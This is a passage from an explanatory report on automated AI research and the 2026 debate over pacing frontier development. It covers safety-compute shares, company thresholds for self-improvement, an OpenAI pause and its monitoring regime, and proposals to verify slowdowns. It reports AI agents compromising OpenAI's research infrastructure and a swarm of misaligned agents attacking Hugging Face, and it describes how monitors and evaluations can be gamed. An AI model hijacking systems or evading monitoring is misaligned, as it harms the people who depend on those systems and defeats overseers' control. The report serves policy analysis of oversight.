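Both studies dealt with problems that had a clear score. Researchers who want to make a model more capable usually have one, and can test the model again after each change. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave when it matters, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much those reveal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgment on such questions is often systematically wrong.

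Agents that learn from human approval could make this worse. People correct the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones they tend to miss. Agents with the same training may also all miss the same problem. Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03 percent. If they share one blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. A company that assumed independence would be far too confident, even if it reported every result correctly.

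Other sciences have made similar mistakes and recovered. Physicists long believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory convinced them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can count on recovering, because a company might discover its mistake only after putting a dangerous model to work. Their argument is strongest for faults that could do irreversible harm, and weaker for a habit like flattery, which companies can notice and correct after release.

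Anthropic is more hopeful. Better methods for weak-to-strong supervision might help train agents to judge work that has no clear score, and a large number of cheap experiments might make up for poor research judgment. But Anthropic also expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them. That would make it more important to design good tests, which models are still weak at.

Safety research may also get slower as the remaining faults get harder. The agents in the August study could try a new idea every half hour. At that pace, one hundred experiments run one after another take about two days. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and if each experiment took three days, the same hundred would take 300 days. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more chips. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety will keep improving, but more slowly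 than capability. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Safety research also gets a small share of computing power. In the September 2026 release that included its automation index, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week it measured. Within AI-driven research, safety's share of the compute was about 12 percent.

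Anthropic calls the figures conservative. The line between the two kinds of research is blurry, and a strict count would leave out work such as a general training improvement that also made a model more honest. A single week may also be unusual, since one large experiment could change the percentages a lot. No outsider has confirmed the split, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check.

Safety's higher share within AI-driven research is mildly encouraging, because we would expect a lower share if automation were helping capabilities more than safety. A low share of compute matters less when experiments need little of it, as in the August study. It will matter more if the important faults show up only in long runs of large models.

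A company that wanted more computing power for safety research could take some of it from customers instead of taking it all from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this option with an economic model. In the model, moving customers' computing power to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in one case, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge, which is much less certain for faults that nobody knows how to measure.

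## What could slow the process, and when would it be used?

AI companies can slow automated research by pausing training, restricting their strongest models or waiting longer before they build the next ones. OpenAI did some of this in July and August 2026, after a security breach. But the companies have not agreed on when they would all slow down, and it is hard to measure whether a company has reached its own thresholds. Most proposals for a wider slowdown call it "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, or of automated AI research in particular.

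### What the companies have promised

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long to develop as in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI promises to tighten security at High, and to halt further development at Critical until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. It plans to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

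Google DeepMind also had two thresholds in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google crosses the first when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google would respond mainly by strengthening protection against theft of the model and reviewing its safety before using it widely inside the company.

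Anthropic once made a broader promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment was in its first policy, from 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. Much of the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers the risk reports the company must publish and how outsiders review them.

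Anthropic's current threshold for automated research, as Cotra summarizes it, requires that the company observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Suppose a new generation of models used to take 20 weeks to develop. Anthropic's threshold would be reached when it took about 10 weeks, and OpenAI's Critical threshold when it took 4. Google gives no exact figure. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold without being close to OpenAI's, and only OpenAI promises to halt when its threshold is reached. METR calls Anthropic's an early warning threshold, so crossing it is a reason to examine the risk more closely and does not mean that a catastrophe is near.

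### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

Anthropic's answer changed from no to yes in three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report on its models up to July 15 | AI had sped up research a good deal, but not by a factor of two |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company might soon meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
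| November 9 | Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | The company had met it |

The last two entries can both be true, although they appear to conflict, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The technical report covers one model. In the prospectus, Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so a company can meet it this way.

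METR's disagreement with the August report is also limited. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and it did not say that they had definitely crossed the line. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be below or above 2.

METR had been harsher about the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It objected, among other things, that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that watched only for full automation could miss the most important part of the change.

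METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. In that section, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company had also decided not to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from the public does little to slow automated research if the company can still use it internally.

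It is unclear what will change now that Anthropic has met the threshold. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company was considering policy changes to preserve human control. Anthropic's position on Claude would rule out the most extreme form of automation but still allow a great deal of acceleration short of that.

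### Why "twice as fast" is hard to measure

Any speed-up factor depends on the earlier pace the company uses as its baseline. Suppose that before AI helped much with research, an index of AI ability rose by an average of 12 points a year, and by 15 points in the best year. A current rise of 27 points a year is 2.25 times the average but only 1.8 times the best year. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, so someone has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as sustained.

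Measurements also lag behind events. If the rate of progress doubled on January 1, a company that measured progress over the previous twelve months would see a factor of 1.5 at the end of June and would not see a factor of 2 until the end of December. By then it would have made as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Measuring over three months would shorten the lag, but the company might have only one or two new models to measure in that time.

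Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on the index used. METR found a steep rise on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The tests are also becoming less informative as models improve, a problem Kinniment and colleagues warned about in November.

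Even a perfect measure of speed would not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the pace has exactly doubled but AI accounts for only about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it isn't obvious whether that meets a threshold of "twice as fast because of AI". The word "plausibly" makes Anthropic's test easier to meet, which is sensible for a warning but would be a weakness in a law, because a company could dispute the cause for months while it continued the research.

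Anthropic can also change its own threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its policy since the previous report. There are good reasons to revise a threshold that turns out to be vague or out of date. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is fixing a flawed threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one, especially when it is close to reaching that threshold.

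### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

The clearest example of a slowdown was a response to a security incident, not to a threshold for automated research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the agents' code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Other research continued. OpenAI reports that most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra, its strongest class of model, went to testing security and safety improvements.

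On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted the model to more secure research environments. Eleven days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also required more monitoring. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

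These measures used a lot of computing power. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a company that monitored half of its computing work would need about 10 percent more overall. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) say that investigating the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing power. OpenAI also says that the security work delayed its frontier research, but doesn't say by how much.

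The restrictions of August 7 produced unusually good evidence about what happens when a company slows down work on one model. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI gives only these percentages, but together they imply roughly the following amounts, with the starting total set at 100:

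| Reinforcement learning work | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Work on the restricted models fell by more than half, but total computing use fell by only about 2 percent, apparently because researchers had found other uses for the chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company slowing down reluctantly would have even more reason to look for other projects.

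The restriction still achieved OpenAI's aim of limiting work with a model that might be dangerous. Training a weaker model carries less risk, and some of the other work may have been on safety. But if researchers used the time to develop better training methods, they could apply those methods to Astra later and make up part of the delay. The figures cover one week and one type of training, so they can't show how much progress OpenAI lost.

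### Proposals to slow the whole industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. They asked for the technical tools and institutions needed for a slowdown, a smaller request than an immediate pause. IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that many policies would fit its request.

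Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, but gave no probability for this forecast.

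Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
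- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Today's models are strong enough to study, so an extra year or two could be very useful. For example, suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away and the defenses against it need 18 months. If AI development ran at half the speed, the ability would be 24 months away, and the defenses would be ready six months early instead of six months late.

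That example assumes that work on defenses continues at its old speed, which may not be realistic. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For instance, developers could read models' reasoning only after they had built models that reasoned in text. If the slowdown also halved the speed of work on defenses, the defenses would take 36 months and arrive a year late. A slowdown therefore helps most if companies can restrict work that makes models more capable while continuing to study the models they already have.

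Pachocki wants both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that companies must meet before continuing development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce these standards. He thinks how fast a company may scale should depend on confidence in safety, so a company with better evidence could go faster.

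IFP proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from that research and toward serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand misuse. OpenAI's figures from August suggest that a company can redirect computing power quickly. IFP's plan also depends on whether a government can influence where it goes.

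People can agree to a conditional plan without agreeing on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Someone who thinks automated research will never reach the threshold has little to lose by accepting the plan. But IFP does not specify the thresholds, and the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two suggests that setting them will be the hardest part.

### What would a speed limit limit?

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include broader measures to pace frontier AI development. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

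One option is to cap the computing power used to train a model. A cap is fairly easy to state and check, but it may not work. According to Kaplan's December article on measuring capabilities for pacing, a limit of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A limit based instead on how well a model predicts text would have missed the large gains from later training.

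A limit on measured ability is closer to what people are worried about. But companies now benefit from high scores, and under a speed limit they would benefit from low ones. A company could choose easier goals for its official tests or leave a model's best tools out of the evaluation, so outside evaluators would have to run the tests themselves and try hard to get the best performance from each model. The company would also learn the score only after training the model, so the rule would need to specify what happens to a model that exceeds the limit.

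Delays avoid some of these problems, because time is easy to measure. Suppose a law required six months between one generation of models and the next, and each generation gained 5 points. Progress would be limited to 10 points a year. But a company could spend the six months preparing a larger jump, and if each generation then gained 10 points, progress would be 20 points a year. A company could also make many small updates and call none of them a new generation. And if the delay applied only to public release, the company could still use the model to build its successor without waiting.

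A law could instead limit how much of the research AI may do without people. It might, for example, require a person to approve every large training run, or to show in a comprehension audit that they understand the work. This would target full self-improvement most directly and slow as little else as possible. However, approval could become a formality if people approved whatever the agents recommended.

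### Would rivals carry on?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to a competitor. It would then have less influence, and the industry might be no slower. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others didn't. Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

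Anthropic's share prospectus suggests that the company is under the same pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that Anthropic will bring in evaluators but won't carry out the rest of its pacing plan alone. On his reading, recursive self-improvement is central to the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. This is hard to reconcile with a call to slow down unless the slowdown applies to everyone, which is what Amodei has asked for.

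Rivals abroad are a harder problem, because American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and go at half speed for a year while their rivals continue at full speed. The Americans make six months' worth of progress and the rivals make twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. The size of the lead therefore limits how long the Americans can slow down alone without falling behind. The lead would shrink less if the rivals depended on copying American models, since they would have less to copy.

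Amodei and IFP both want to extend the lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The argument works for a limited slowdown, but a long one would need an agreement that includes China, and the same controls could make China less willing to join.

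### Could anyone check?

OpenAI's August figures show why a slowdown would be difficult to verify from outside. When the company restricted its strongest models, its total use of computing power fell by only about 2 percent. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were could not have known whether the company was following the restriction. To find out, the inspector would need to know what the chips were doing.

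Embedded evaluators could learn this at a company that cooperates. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators depend on agreements with the AI companies. Nobody has a similar arrangement in China.

IFP wants the government and industry to develop the missing technology together. Its proposals include test sites for secure hardware, prizes for good verification methods, and one data center where outsiders could fully verify what the computers are doing. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring computing power abroad without the other country's help. None of this would be ready quickly, so IFP wants to start before anyone has decided to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic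 has understated the barriers to controlling AI.

### Who would lose, and who would gain?

A slowdown could also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of each month of delay. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for speed is defense, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect computer systems and stop dangerous agents. He still considers it absurd to race forward regardless of the consequences.

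IFP replies that slowing automated research need not slow medicine. Hospitals can keep finding new benefits in today's models for years, and computing power no longer used for self-improvement could help them do so. Even with a limit, progress could also remain much faster than it is now. The reply is persuasive for uses that need only current models, but weaker for cures that depend on models nobody has built yet.

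Some critics are more concerned about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed the slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favorably. An agreement among the leaders could protect their position, since a newcomer would have to pay for the same monitoring and audits with far less revenue.

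Rules that apply only to the most capable models would partly answer this, because a smaller company could catch up before the rules applied to it. IFP also rejects measures that would systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the law. These are real concessions from the head of an AI company, but they don't settle Karpf's question of who should set the pace. An elected government could answer that question with more authority than any company.

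### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States has no law that limits the speed of automated AI research. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require safety plans, incident reports or audits. Amodei's proposed speed limit is still an outline, and the companies' pledges in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are voluntary. Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should prevent states from passing their own. Amodei and Mowshowitz both oppose blocking state laws on the most capable models. The three bills Amodei supports to keep the American lead deal with chips and would not limit the pace of research.

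IFP has asked Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, and wants the center to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability. IFP argues that unprepared politicians might otherwise respond to a crisis with a much cruder measure, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers. Such a ban would slow automated research, but it would also take computing power away from medicine, safety research and other uses.

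During a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments also have a wider dialogue on AI. IFP wants them to use that dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to check each other's compliance. The hotline would let one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it wouldn't commit either to slow down.
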